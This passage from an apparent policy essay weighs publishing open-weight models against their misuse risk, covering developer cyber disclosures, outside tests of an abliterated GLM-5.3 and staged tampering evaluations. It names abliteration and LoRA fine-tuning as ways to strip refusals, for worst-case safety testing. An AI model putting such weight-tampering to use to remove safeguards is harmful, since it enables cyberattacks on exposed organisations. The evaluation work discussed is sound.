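The review covered releases up to April 2026, and developers of the leading open models since then have varied in how much they disclose. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber ability or safeguards. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published scores on two cyber benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate the model before it released the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Moonshot published a cyber score for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its restrictions on training data. These disclosures are useful information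 about the models as built, but benchmark scores and stronger refusals don't show what an attacker could achieve by changing the weights.

Outsiders have run some of the missing tests, including Anthropic, which tested an abliterated GLM-5.3. According to Tom's Hardware, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash still refused 14% of harmful requests after abliteration. Anthropic also cites a late-September CAISI report, which found that GLM-5.3 could fully automate exploits at a level similar to Anthropic's Mythos. Both results came too late to affect the decision to publish.

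### The case for publishing

Decisions about thresholds should take into account the benefits of open weights. AISI says users can run open models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change. It also says some of its own safety research needs access to the weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. More people can look for weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards for it.

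These are strong arguments for publishing most models. They are weaker for a model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold after modification, because the developer can give access only to selected researchers and defenders, as Z.ai did for two weeks. The drawback is that the developer chooses who gets access and will probably overlook smaller organisations.

People still disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, called this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital can't. Both could be right about different targets. A company that updates its software automatically can benefit quickly when an open model finds a flaw,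 but an organisation with old equipment may remain exposed for years.

Worst-case testing could also keep small developers out. Casper and colleagues say that the computing costs of fine-tuning make tampering tests especially hard to run across thousands of models. A company that spent $200,000 on a model can't afford a $1 million simulated attack. It shouldn't have to, because an attacker with $1 million could build a better model from scratch. The simulated attacker's budget should therefore rise with the cost of building the model.

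Small developers can also test in stages. Abliteration and a short LoRA run cost little for a small model. If the modified model's score plus a generous margin is still well below the threshold, the developer has little reason to pay for months of reinforcement learning. If it comes close, the developer can run more expensive tests or ask a government institute to do so. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* describes a three-step framework by Mougan and colleagues for deciding whether a required evaluation justifies its burden, which includes computing, staff effort and delays to release. Running a cheap screening test on every model and an expensive one on the few near the threshold would fit that framework.

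Overstating the danger can also do harm. If a developer withholds a model because it scores well on multiple-choice biology tests, but the model would have given novices no real help, people lose its benefits without becoming any safer. The laboratory trial shows that this could happen. Repeated false alarms might also make developers and governments less willing to act on a well-supported warning.

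Better evidence about real-world help would reduce both kinds of mistake, but a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes months, and a developer may have only weeks before release. Özcan and colleagues take a middle position, favouring openness where society can manage the risks, along with investment in public preparedness. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly calls for clear thresholds for open release, stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. Preparedness also protects against models already published, which decisions about future releases cannot do.
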